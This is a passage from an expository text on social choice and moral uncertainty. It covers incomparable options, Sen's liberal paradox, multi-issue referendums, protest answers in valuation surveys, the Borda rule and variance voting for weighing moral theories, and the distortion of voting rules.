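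A ballot that allowed only rankings with ties would not help, even if it listed all three options. Nadia would want to tie the hike with the museum and also with the museum plus coffee. Any ranking that did this would also have to tie the museum with the museum plus coffee, but she prefers the museum with coffee.

Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of numbers cannot represent parity either. One difficulty is that a small improvement may not register. Suppose Nadia rates the museum at 40 to 70 and the hike at 45 to 65, and the organisers count an option as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. The ranges overlap, so the two are correctly left unranked. But if the coffee raises the museum's range to 41 to 71, the new range overlaps with the old one, so the organisers can't tell that she wants the coffee.

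A better remedy is to let people leave pairs unranked. Brown argues that when a ranking has gaps, an option counts as one of the best if nothing available is better, even if it isn't at least as good as everything else. He imagines promising a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. She has no grounds for complaint if no sight is more impressive than the cathedral, even if the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be ranked against each other.

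The organisers have to ask voters about gaps directly, since choices alone won't reveal them. Brown proves that if people may choose any option that nothing else beats, the same choices always fit a second ranking in which every tie is replaced by a gap. An approval ballot, on which voters mark every option they would accept, therefore can't distinguish Nadia from a member who is indifferent, but adding a box marked "I can't compare these" could. In a single pairwise vote, ticking the box would have the same effect as a tie, since neither side gains, but it would stop the organisers from drawing the false inference about the coffee. Moral theories can have similar gaps, which complicates weighing several theories against each other.

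### Rights and Sen's liberal paradox

People also care about who makes a decision, and this can be hard to express as a ranking even when every individual has a complete ranking. Amartya Sen showed this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using an example with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people he called the prude and the lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
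| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it |
| The lewd | The prude reads it | The lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than expose the lewd man to its influence. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more.

Suppose society should let the prude and the lewd man each decide about his own reading, and should also follow any preference they share. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so society ranks "nobody" above "the prude". The lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so society ranks "the lewd" above "nobody". Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so society ranks "the prude" above "the lewd". These three rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, it must override either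 one man's right or a preference that both hold.

Sen's theorem generalises the example. If a rule accepts every combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and gives at least two people each the final say over one pair of options, it will sometimes produce a cycle. A filter like Dworkin's would break the cycle in the example, because the two men's agreement depends on their preferences about each other's reading. But it would discard part of what each man values, so a council that wants to count everything can't use it.

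Robert Nozick offered a different reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his view, rights are not part of the social ranking. People fix certain features of the world by exercising their rights, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. If the prude decides not to read the book and the lewd decides to read it, society has no choice left to make by voting.

In *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura described rights with a game form, which lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves. A right to choose one's own reading is then a set of permitted moves, which can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences.

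They used the choice of a shirt to show how this differs from Sen's definition. Suppose two people can each wear white or blue, and WB means that the first wears white and the second blue. The first person likes to match and ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, WW, BB, BW, WB. The second likes to differ and ranks them BW, WB, WW, BB. Neither knows what the other will wear, so each picks the shirt whose worst result is least bad. The first person wears blue to avoid WB, and the second wears white to avoid BB, so the outcome is BW.

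The first person would have preferred WW, which differs from BW only in the colour of his own shirt. On Sen's definition, his right requires society to follow his preference between those two outcomes, so society has violated it. But nobody stopped him from wearing white. It is more natural to say, as the game-form account does, that he exercised his right and was unlucky.

Gaertner and his co-authors recognised that this reply does not remove the conflict with unanimous preferences. If both men are free to read or leave the book, the prude will leave it and the lewd will read it, although both would prefer the prude to read it. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd promises not to, but each would have a reason to break his promise, and somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading.

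The game-form account suits values such as Dev's because it treats a claim about who should decide as a claim about the procedure. A council could respect his view by giving the riverside families a veto or by letting only them vote. He can't make either change through his ballot. The council could first hold a vote on who should decide, but it would still have to choose who could take part in that vote.

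Kevin Roberts (2006) shows in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that Arrow's framework leaves little room for weighing rights against people's welfare within the social ranking. A rule in that framework must accept every possible set of preferences, including those in which a given person prefers y to x. The descriptions of the options therefore cannot include the information that this person does well in x and badly in y.

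Roberts also considers rules that combine measures of individual welfare with other information, such as facts about rights. Even without requiring the rule to respect unanimity, he finds that it can combine the two in a ranking of outcomes only if the planner can compare levels of welfare between people, such as judging that one person is worse off than another. A planner who can make only level comparisons still cannot give separate considerations independent weights, which makes it hard to count rights as one factor among others.

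### Conditional values

A person's preferences on an issue are separable if what she wants on that issue does not depend on how others turn out. Many preferences are not separable. Someone may want a new library only if the town doesn't build a swimming pool, because the town can't afford to run both.

Suppose three voters each vote yes (Y) or no (N) on a library, a pool and a clinic.

| | Library | Pool | Clinic |
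|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Y | Y | N |
| Second voter | Y | N | Y |
| Third voter | N | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y |

Every project passes by two votes to one, so the result is YYY, which nobody chose.

Whether this is a bad result depends on information that the ballots leave out. If the three voters have separable preferences and care equally about every project, YYY is the best compromise. Each voter gets the result they want on two of the three projects, for a total of six. Adopting any one voter's full list would satisfy that voter on all three projects and the other two voters on one each, for a total of five.

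Suppose instead that the town can afford only two projects, and that approving all three would bankrupt it. Each voter has picked a favourite pair and ranks YYY last, but the ballots are the same as before. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou's *A Problem with Referendums* (2000) shows that when preferences are not separable, voting on issues simultaneously can produce an outcome that is bad for everyone.

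Real elections can also produce combinations that nobody voted for. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker (1998) reported in *The paradox of multiple elections* that, in a set of California ballots, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. This alone is weak evidence of harm. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible sets of answers, so the winning set can easily match nobody's ballot even if every voter has separable preferences. To find out whether the voters disliked the result, researchers would need to ask them how their answers depended on one another.

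Issue-by-issue ballots are also hard to fill in. Someone who wants the library only if the pool fails can't answer "Do you want the library?" without guessing how others will vote on the pool. If she guesses wrong, her vote goes against her own preference.

The council could let people vote on whole packages, but the list would soon grow too long, as it did with the versions of the dam. It could also decide the issues one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. If it settled rehousing before the dam, a resident who wanted the dam only with rehousing would know how to vote. But a resident who wanted to pay for new houses only if the town built the dam would need the opposite order, so whoever set the agenda would be choosing which resident to accommodate.

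A third possibility is a ballot on which people state conditional preferences. Jérôme Lang and Lirong Xia (2016) survey such formats in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*. For each issue, a voter lists the other issues her preference depends on and says what she wants for each combination of their outcomes. If there are ten yes-or-no issues and her preference on each depends on at most two others, those two can turn out in four ways. She then gives at most four answers per issue, or forty in total, instead of ranking 1,024 packages.

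Forty answers are still a lot to ask of someone who came to vote on a library. The saving also disappears if an issue depends on many others, since each extra dependency doubles the number of answers needed for that issue. Voters may also have conditions that run in opposite directions, and finding the winning package can take far more computation than adding up votes on each issue. A representative who votes on whole packages can take links between issues into account, but only as well as she understands them.

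### Protest answers and refused trade-offs

Environmental economists have long dealt with people who reject the format they are given. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a natural good, such as a wetland or an endangered species, and ask how much people would pay to protect it, often through higher taxes. Some respondents refuse to name a sum. Others give zero although they care about the wetland, or demand an impossibly large amount when asked what compensation they would accept for losing it.

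Researchers often ask such people for their reasons. If a respondent gives zero because she can't afford more or has no interest in the wetland, they treat the zero as her valuation. If she says that nature has no price or that the polluter should pay, they usually classify it as a protest answer. In *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (2010), Jürgen Meyerhoff and Ulf Liebe examined more than a hundred surveys and found that, on average, a little under a fifth of respondents gave protest answers, though the rate varied widely.

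That figure includes people who think nature and money are incomparable, but also people who distrust the government with their taxes or think somebody else should pay. The latter might have a ranking of wetlands and money and object only to the proposed bill. Researchers also differ in which reasons they count as protests, so part of the variation between surveys may reflect their definitions.

Many researchers drop protest answers before calculating an average, but the result depends on how they treat those answers. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents offer an average of 20 dollars each and the other 20 refuse to price the wetland. If the researchers drop the refusals, the average is 20 dollars, and applying it to the whole population assumes that the people who refused would have paid as much as everyone else. If they count the refusals as zero, the average falls to 16 dollars, as though those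 people did not care. If the researchers had instead asked how much compensation people would accept, a refusal could mean that no sum was enough, which would leave the average undefined.

Dropping these answers is defensible, because the survey is supposed to measure willingness to pay and a respondent who rejects the question hasn't given a measurement. But the resulting average then describes only people who accept trade-offs between nature and money. A government that uses it to decide whether to destroy the wetland leaves out the objectors, who are the people most likely to hold a constraint against doing so.

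Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people say they would not trade for anything, but some of these refusals are less firm than they look. *How serious are expressions of protected values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) found that many participants relaxed their refusal after they were asked to think of counterexamples, and that participants were more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely. For people like these, a survey that took every refusal literally would overstate the number of absolute constraints. But finding an exception does not show that a person would trade the value for enough of something else, since she may have replaced a simple prohibition with a more careful one.

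In 1993 a panel chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on conducting contingent valuation surveys. It recommended asking people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, with an explicit option not to answer, and asking those who took that option to explain why. Researchers can then report refusals and the reasons for them alongside the survey's estimate, which can't include them.

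## Can moral theories of different structure share one ballot?

A person can face the same mismatch of formats when deciding alone. Suppose a councillor finds merit in both Ana's case and Bo's. She gives some weight to the theory that the town should do whatever most increases people's welfare, and some to the theory that nobody may build on graves whatever the gain. She could know every fact about the dam and still be unsure which theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares it to an election in which the voters are moral theories.

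A theory's weight in this election is the councillor's credence in it, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that she gives to its being correct. MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons to choose an option its "choiceworthiness". If every theory measured this on the same scale, MacAskill and colleagues would have her multiply an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in a theory on which the dam is 10 units better than the park, and 0.4 in one on which it is 20 units worse. The dam's expected advantage is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she should choose the park, even though she thinks the dam is more likely to be the better option.

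This sum requires magnitudes within each theory and an exchange rate between theories, and both may be missing. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism except that a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The value of giving somebody nine more years of life doesn't provide a single exchange rate between the two theories, because the rate depends on who gets the years. Suppose, as in an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, that the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is worth 9 units on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on the prioritarian one, which implies an exchange rate of 9 to 1. Extending a life from 64 years to 73 is again worth 9 units on the utilitarian scale but only about 0.54 on the prioritarian one, which implies a rate of about 17 to 1.

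### What a theory can put on the ballot

Some theories provide no measure of how much worse one act is than another. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics may be one of them. It treats murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. Other theories may not even rank acts. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, gives the example of an extreme libertarian view on which some acts violate people's rights and all others are equally acceptable, so it only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. He also lists theories with infinite values, theories with several dimensions of value, and common-sense morality, which probably mixes precise comparisons, rough ones and constraints.

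Merely ordinal theories may be rarer than they look. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999 to it, and bombing a school. A merely ordinal theory could rank these correctly, but it could not imply that the bombing is much worse than either gift while the smaller gift is only a little worse than the larger. The article calls this absurd and doubts that a rational person could give such a theory any credence. It proposes that many supposedly ordinal theories have rough magnitudes, and represents each by a set of complete numerical scales. A comparison counts as part of the theory only if all the scales agree on it.

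This handles Nadia's free coffee better than separate ranges did, because every scale in the set can put the museum with coffee above the museum alone. It helps less with a purely ordinal theory, because the set must then include scales with gaps of every size, and the decision rules that still work forbid very few options.

### The Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories are merely ordinal and look to voting theory for a rule. In one of their cases, a judge is confident a defendant is innocent but knows a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can find him guilty (A), order a retrial (B), which makes a riot much less likely, or acquit him (C). The credences below differ slightly from theirs.

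| Credence | Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A form of utilitarianism | A | B | C |
| 0.35 | A form of common-sense morality | B | C | A |
| 0.25 | A deontological theory | C | B | A |

A judge would convict an innocent man if she followed the theory she found most credible, an approach philosophers call My Favourite Theory. She would also convict him if she chose the option most likely to be right, which they call My Favourite Option. Either way, she would disregard her credence of 0.60 that conviction is the worst thing she could do, and her certainty that a retrial is at least second best.

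The Borda rule uses the whole ranking. An option gets one point from a theory for every option ranked below it, and the judge weights those points by her credence in the theory. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, the totals are:

- A: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- B: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35
- C: 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

The retrial wins easily. It would also win by majority comparison, since theories with a combined credence of 0.60 rank it above conviction and theories with a combined credence of 0.75 rank it above acquittal. Voting theorists often prefer rules that always elect such a winner when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules for moral uncertainty because the rules can respond perversely when a person changes her mind. In another of their cases, a military commander has four options, and a standard rule of this kind selects option D. She then hears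 new arguments for a theory that ranks D above B, and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The rule now selects B, so raising her credence in the theory has led to a result that the theory ranks lower. The Borda rule cannot fail in this way when all the theories are purely ordinal.

The Borda rule is also easy for human voters to manipulate, for example by ranking a strong rival last. That does not matter here, since the judge already knows how each theory ranks her options. (A related proposal, the moral parliament, has delegates for the theories bargain with each other instead of casting ballots.)

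Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that polling people about what to do, with moral theories left out, only moves the weighing of moral considerations elsewhere, often to a place where it is hard to see. They discuss this in the context of AI systems, whose designers often rely on combining many people's views.

### Splitting an option

The retrial's victory depends on how the judge lists her options. Suppose she could announce the guilty verdict in any of three wordings, each slightly kinder than the next, and every theory ranks the kinder wordings higher. She now has five options, which each theory scores from 4 for the best to 0 for the worst. The best-worded conviction scores 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.80, while the retrial scores 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.55. Conviction now beats the retrial only because the guilty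 verdict is listed in three wordings.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by assigning each option a size, called its measure, so that all the sizes add up to 1. Splitting an option divides its size among the parts. An option's score from a theory is now the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If conviction, retrial and acquittal each have size 1/3, the retrial scores about 0.23 and conviction −0.13. After conviction is split into three wordings, each wording has size 1/9. The best one scores 0.09, but the retrial stays at 0.23 and wins.

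The repair works fully when every theory regards the new versions as equally good, as in the book's example of flicking a railway switch to the left or to the right. It works only partly when the theories rank the versions, because the best one still gains from having inferior copies ranked below it. If the judge's credences were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the retrial would beat conviction by 0.20 to 0 before the split and lose to the best-worded conviction by 0.20 to 0.22 after it. The gain in score would be the same however small the improvement in wording was, which weakens the possible defence that kinder wording is a real improvement.

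The judge also needs a way to set each option's size. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, discusses the suggestion that an option's size should be the credence a person would have given it before seeing any evidence. He finds it implausible that these old credences should determine what a conscientious person does today. He also points out that adding a duplicate of an option, rather than dividing one, increases the total size of the pair and can still affect the scores. Tarsney doubts that anyone can define a general measure without reaching wildly implausible conclusions in practice.

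Removing a losing option can change the winner too. In another case from the book, a manager must choose among three applicants. He has credence 0.30 in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 0.30 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.40 in one that ranks them C, A, B. If first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, weighted by credence, C wins with 1.10, ahead of A with 1.00 and B with 0.90. If A then withdraws, B beats C by 0.60 to 0.40, although no theory's ranking of B and C has changed.

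Tarsney thinks this sensitivity to other options shows that the Borda rule adds magnitudes to merely ordinal theories. The sensitivity would make sense if the number of options between two others were evidence of the distance between them, but a merely ordinal theory has no such distances. The rule introduces them by making every step the same size. On a Borda count, the two donations and the bombed school score 2, 1 and 0, as though withholding one dollar from charity were as serious as the further step to bombing a school.

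MacAskill and colleagues defend equal steps with the principle that all options should tie if, for every pair, a person thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda rule satisfies this principle. But if her credence is split evenly between a theory that ranks three options A, B, C and one that ranks them C, B, A, the principle makes all three tie, and a cautious person might prefer B, which is never worst. They answer that anyone who is neutral about risk when theories have magnitudes should be neutral here too.

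### Variance voting

Equal steps are harder to defend when theories do have magnitudes. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two theories that have equal credence and no exchange rate between them. The rescaled columns were calculated using the rule that MacAskill and colleagues recommend.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 1 rescaled | Theory 2 rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
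| A | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

If we averaged the original numbers, C would win with 50, just ahead of B with 49.5, but only because Theory 2 happens to use bigger numbers. The Borda rule gives a three-way tie, even though B is nearly the best option on both theories. Variance voting subtracts each theory's mean from its numbers and divides the results by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Both theories then have the same variance (the standard deviation squared), and B wins clearly.

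The aim is to give equally credible theories "equal say". A theory that rated all options the same would have no influence on the choice, so a theory's influence can be measured by how far its ratings are from the nearest set of uniform ratings. That distance depends only on the standard deviation of its ratings and the number of options. Equalising the variance therefore puts every theory the same distance from having no influence.

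Ted Lockhart earlier proposed equalising the range, so that every theory gives its best option the same number and its worst option the same number. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this favours theories that sort almost all options into two groups. Suppose Sophie has credence 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies and treats all wrongs as about equally bad. The rest of her credence is in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people into lives of agony to saving ten billion lives. If both scales cover all possible options and have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Even with only 0.01 credence in the absolutist theory, Sophie then may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Equalising the variance instead shrinks the absolutist theory's range, because ratings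 in two widely separated groups have a large variance.

Rescaling theories by their variance creates its own distortions, as Tarsney shows with a choice among ten options. Nine are reasonable, and every theory ranks the tenth last. On half of the theories, the tenth option falls short of the best by about ten times as much as the second worst does. On the other half, it falls short by about ten billion times as much. This gives those theories an enormous variance, so rescaling makes their ratings of the nine reasonable options almost equal. They lose nearly all influence over the choice among those nine because they rate the tenth even lower than the other theories do.

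### Combining different kinds of theory

Most people have some credence in moral theories with different structures. Tarsney compares three ways to combine such theories: reduce them all to the structure they share, add structure to those with less, or combine similar theories before bringing in the others.

Reducing every theory to a ranking of options misrepresents theories that also have magnitudes. In Tarsney's example, Alice has credence 0.49 in a theory on which only pleasure has value, 0.49 in one on which both pleasure and beauty have value, and 0.02 in an ordinal theory. Since the first two theories agree about pleasure, Tarsney uses its value to set a common scale for them. One of Alice's options is better by 1 unit on the pleasure theory and is also preferred on the ordinal theory. The other is better by 100 units on the theory that includes beauty. If Alice keeps only the rankings,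 the option with the 1-unit advantage wins by 0.51 to 0.49.

Discarding magnitudes can also make a series of choices worse on every theory. Suppose Alice has equal credence in three theories and faces three decisions, each between two options. In each decision, one option is better by 1 unit on two of the theories, and the other is better by 10 units on the third, with a different theory in the minority each time. Following the majority every time yields a total of 2 units on each theory, while doing the opposite yields 10 on each.

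MacAskill and colleagues convert ordinal rankings to Borda scores and then equalise the variance. Adding structure in this way misrepresents the theories that have less of it. Infinitely many scales fit any ranking, and nothing in an ordinal theory favours the one with equal steps. Tarsney puts little weight on this charge of arbitrariness, since someone can always find an argument for one scale over another. He is more concerned that the method does not generalise. It is hard to see what the equivalent of a Borda score would be for a theory with circular rankings or several dimensions of value.

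Tarsney tentatively prefers the staged approach. In his example, Betty can save five people from a truck with failed brakes only by destroying the truck, along with its innocent driver and a dozen priceless works of art.

| Theory | Credence | Kill the driver | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure has value | 0.30 | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty have value | 0.30 | −230 | −100 |
| Killing an innocent threat is required to save others | 0.25 | Permitted | Forbidden |
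| Killing an innocent threat is wrong | 0.15 | Forbidden | Permitted |

Betty first combines the two theories that have magnitudes. Killing the driver scores 0.30 × −30 + 0.30 × −230 = −78, and doing nothing scores −60, so together they favour doing nothing. They then enter the final vote as a bloc with credence 0.60, and doing nothing wins by 0.75 to 0.25. If all four theories had voted separately on what was permitted, killing would have won by 0.55 to 0.45.

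The pleasure theory favours killing the driver, but its 0.30 counts towards doing nothing because that is the bloc's verdict. The final vote also ignores the margin within the bloc, so −78 against −60 has the same effect as −78 against zero. The result can depend on which theories Betty groups together. Tarsney limits this problem by grouping theories only when the same rule suits them all, and then holding a single final vote.

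Voting by bloc can also have the perverse result that an option wins because a person lost confidence in a theory that favoured it. In MacAskill's example, a person has credence 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B and B above C. The person also has credence 2/9 in a theory that rates A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one that rates them at 0, 10 and 20. These last two theories both give magnitudes, so they form a bloc, which favours C and outvotes the ordinal theory by 5/9 to 4/9. If the person abandons the theory that rates A at 20, the ordinal theory's credence becomes 4/7 and the other remaining theory's becomes 3/7, so A wins. Tarsney replies that the rival approaches have the same defect once a person is uncertain about facts as well as morality, because they too combine some possibilities before others.

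### Gaps and approval voting

None of these rules works well for a theory that leaves some options unranked. The philosopher Lee Elkin argued in 2024 that the Borda approach fails for such theories even when extended to incomplete rankings. For example, suppose a theory about Nadia's outing ranks the museum with coffee above the museum alone but does not rank either against the hike. If each option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, the museum with coffee gets 1, the museum alone gets −1, and the hike gets 0. These scores place the hike between the two museum trips, although the theory does not rank it there.

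Elkin recommends approval voting instead, partly because it is simpler. A theory can approve both the museum with coffee and the hike without comparing them, and the option approved by theories with the most total credence wins. But the ballot again looks the same whether a theory ranks the two equally or leaves them unranked.

The result also depends on what counts as approval. If a theory approves only the options it permits, and permits only the best ones, approval voting becomes My Favourite Option. In the judge's case, conviction would win with 0.40. If theories could also approve options that are good enough, the retrial might win. But an ordinal theory has no standard for "good enough", so the judge would have to supply one.

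### Gustafsson's objection

According to Gustafsson, all the rules that do not use an exchange rate share a further problem. Suppose the councillor has credence 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. She will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a bold option worth 5 on the theory that gained and 1 on the other.

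With only two options and opposite rankings, the Borda rule, variance voting, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option all select the option that the more credible theory prefers, so she will choose the bold option in either case. But whichever theory is true, the chance that the new argument favours it is 0.6. On that theory, her policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe option would give her 4. She can therefore know in advance that her policy is worse whichever theory is true. This calculation requires no exchange rate, because it compares the two policies within one theory at a time.

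Anyone who finds it odd that the stakes depend on which theory the new argument supports can turn to Gustafsson's more complicated case, which lacks that feature. The councillor could also choose the safe option in advance and stick to it. Gustafsson replies that she would then be ignoring moral evidence, and that there is no reason her earlier credences should govern her later choices. Tarsney's procedure would have the same problem whenever it left the two theories to the final vote.

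Gustafsson concludes that a rule without comparisons between theories must either allow results like this or let a choice depend on options that are no longer available. A one-to-one exchange rate would solve the councillor's problem, because the bold option would then have an expected value of 3.4 at the moment of choice and she would take the safe one. But Gustafsson, who once defended My Favourite Theory, still thinks any such rate seems arbitrary, because moral theories typically include no way to compare their units with those of their rivals.

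## How much does a simple ballot leave out?

There is often no common scale for comparing values across moral theories or across people. If Ana gives the park 9 points and Eli gives the dam 9, nothing guarantees that their points stand for equally strong wishes. Most public ballots avoid this problem by not asking how strongly anyone feels. For values that fit a ranking, as Ana's do, theorists have calculated how much worse the outcome can be when ballots leave this out, and experimenters have asked voters whether they notice the omission.

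### Counting messages

The number of different messages a format allows limits how much it can express. The base-2 logarithm of that number gives the limit in bits. A 10-bit format allows as many messages as there are ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions. The table gives the counts for a ballot with ten options.

| Format | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Name one option | 10 | 3.3 |
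| Approve any number of options | 1,024 | 10 |
| Divide 10 points among the options | 92,378 | 16.5 |
| Rank all ten without ties | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Rank all ten and mark which steps are large | 1,857,945,600 | 30.8 |
| Score each option from 0 to 10 | 25,937,424,601 | 34.6 |

More bits do not always mean more useful information. In a ranking of ten options, the order of the bottom seven accounts for 12.3 of the 21.8 bits, and a voter may barely have thought about those seven. A ranking also omits which options the voter finds acceptable, which an approval ballot records. Of two voters with the same ranking, one may approve only her favourite and the other her top nine.

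### Sen's informational basis

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that receive only orderings. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen instead gave each person a utility number for every option and asked which comparisons between those numbers a rule may use. The permitted comparisons are the rule's informational basis.

Sen proved that cardinal utilities don't help if they can't be compared between people. Suppose Ana's utilities for the park and the dam are 9 and 4. Her zero point and unit are arbitrary, so 900 and 1 would represent her preferences equally well. The size of the gap is meaningful only relative to her gaps between other options, and under Arrow's independence condition a rule can't use those gaps to rank the park against the dam. A council that asks for scores must therefore also assume that a point means the same thing from every voter.

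If the council can compare residents' gains and losses, it can add up their utilities. If it can compare only their levels of well-being, such as whether Ana would be worse off with the dam than Eli with the park, it can't add up utilities, but it can pick the option whose worst-off resident does best. Sen thought ordinal input contains too little information because it supports neither kind of comparison.

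Comparisons of gains and losses between people need not be exact. Sen remarked that we can easily accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. He proposed ranking two options whenever every admissible way of weighing one person's gains and losses against another's produces the same order, and leaving other pairs unranked.

Roberts objects that comparable utilities still leave much out. Suppose the council can compare both people's utility levels and the gaps between them. Those comparisons stay the same if we add the same amount to everyone's utility or multiply everyone's by the same positive number, so the rule must give the same result after either change. It therefore can't distinguish a town where everyone is destitute from one where everyone is rich.

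The rule also can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Suppose it treats utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) for two residents as equally good. Halving all four numbers and adding 5 shows that it must also treat (10, 10) and (9, 12) as equally good. Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 shows the same for (10, 10) and (6, 18). So if the rule allows one resident to lose 1 unit so that the other gains 2, it must also allow a loss of 4 for a gain of 8. To avoid this, the council would need a fixed reference point, such as an agreed level of utility that counts as poverty.

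Roberts's limits on weighing rights against welfare also persist even with both kinds of comparison. A fact such as whether an option involves coercion can only override utility altogether or change how much weight each person's utility gets. It can't count against the option by a fixed amount that a large enough gain in welfare would outweigh.

A council that has only rankings can still guess at the utilities behind them. Roberts notes that the Borda rule's equal steps between ranks are such a guess, since without further information there is no reason to expect one gap to be larger than another. But this guess can be badly wrong in a particular election, even if it is reasonable on average.

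### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how badly a voting rule can perform when ballots record only limited information about preferences. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives the standard definition. Each voter has a utility of zero or more for every option, and each voter's utilities add up to 1. The welfare of option x, W(x), is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. If a rule elects w when x* is the option with the highest welfare, the loss is the ratio W(x*)/W(w). The rule's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible utilities.

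For example, 100 voters choose between a and b.

| | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 51 voters | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Each of 49 voters | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26.01 | 73.99 |

Majority rule elects a, although b has 2.84 times its welfare. This is close to the worst possible case with two options. At least half the voters support a majority winner, and each of them values it at 0.5 or more, so it gets at least a quarter of the total welfare. The other option therefore has at most three times as much.

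Electing the minority's choice would be no safer. The same ballots could have come from 49 voters who slightly prefer b and 51 who care only about a, and electing b would then give a ratio of about 3. Choosing by coin toss would yield 50 units on average, a ratio of 1.48 in the example, but few towns would accept a coin toss after a vote.

The figure of 2.84 depends on the assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) mentions another convention, which gives each voter's favourite a utility of 1 and her least favourite 0. With two options, this makes the lukewarm voters' preferences count as strongly as everyone else's, so a has a total of 51, b has 49, and majority rule causes no loss. Measuring the loss therefore requires first deciding how to compare people's utilities.

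### Worst cases for rankings

The worst-case distortion grows with the number of options. With n voters and m options, a plurality winner has at least n/m votes, and each supporter values it at 1/m or more, so its welfare is at least n/m². No option's welfare can exceed n, so plurality rule's distortion is at most m².

Suppose 101 voters choose among ten options. Option a wins with 11 votes, and the others get 10 each. The supporters of a are almost indifferent and value every option at 0.1, while everyone else values a at zero, so a is worth 1.1 in total. The ten supporters of b value b at 1 and everything else at zero. The remaining 80 voters value b at 0.5, the same as their own favourite. Option b is then worth 51.1 in total, about 46 times as much as a.

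Full rankings would reveal the problem here, because b would come second on 80 ballots. But in other elections, even full rankings leave a loss of the same order. Ghasemi and colleagues report that distortion grows at least as fast as m² under any deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same winner from the same ballots. If the rule can use a lottery, the best achievable distortion grows in proportion to √m. Going from ten options to forty multiplies m² by sixteen but only doubles √m.

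These results describe how distortion grows, but when Ebadian and colleagues calculated its exact value for several lottery rules with up to five options, they found it much lower than the general bounds suggest. They also proved that the worst case for any set of rankings always occurs with voters who value their top few options equally and the rest not at all. An approval ballot could show how many options each of these voters values, but a ranking doesn't.

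Some theorists assume instead that voters and options are points in a space, such as homes and possible sites for a library, and measure how bad an option is for a voter by the distance between them. They then divide the voters' total distance to the chosen option by the smallest total possible. No deterministic voting rule can guarantee a ratio below 3, and some rules guarantee a ratio of at most 3 however many options there are.

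Suppose 50 voters live midway between sites a and b, which are a kilometre apart, and another 50 live beside b. If the midway voters all rank a first, the vote is tied. If a is then chosen, the voters travel 75 kilometres in total, three times the 25 they would travel to b. The ratio of 3 doesn't grow with the number of sites because distances limit how much voters' travel can differ. Someone who is indifferent between two sites that are far apart must live far from both, so she has to travel far even if the better site is chosen.

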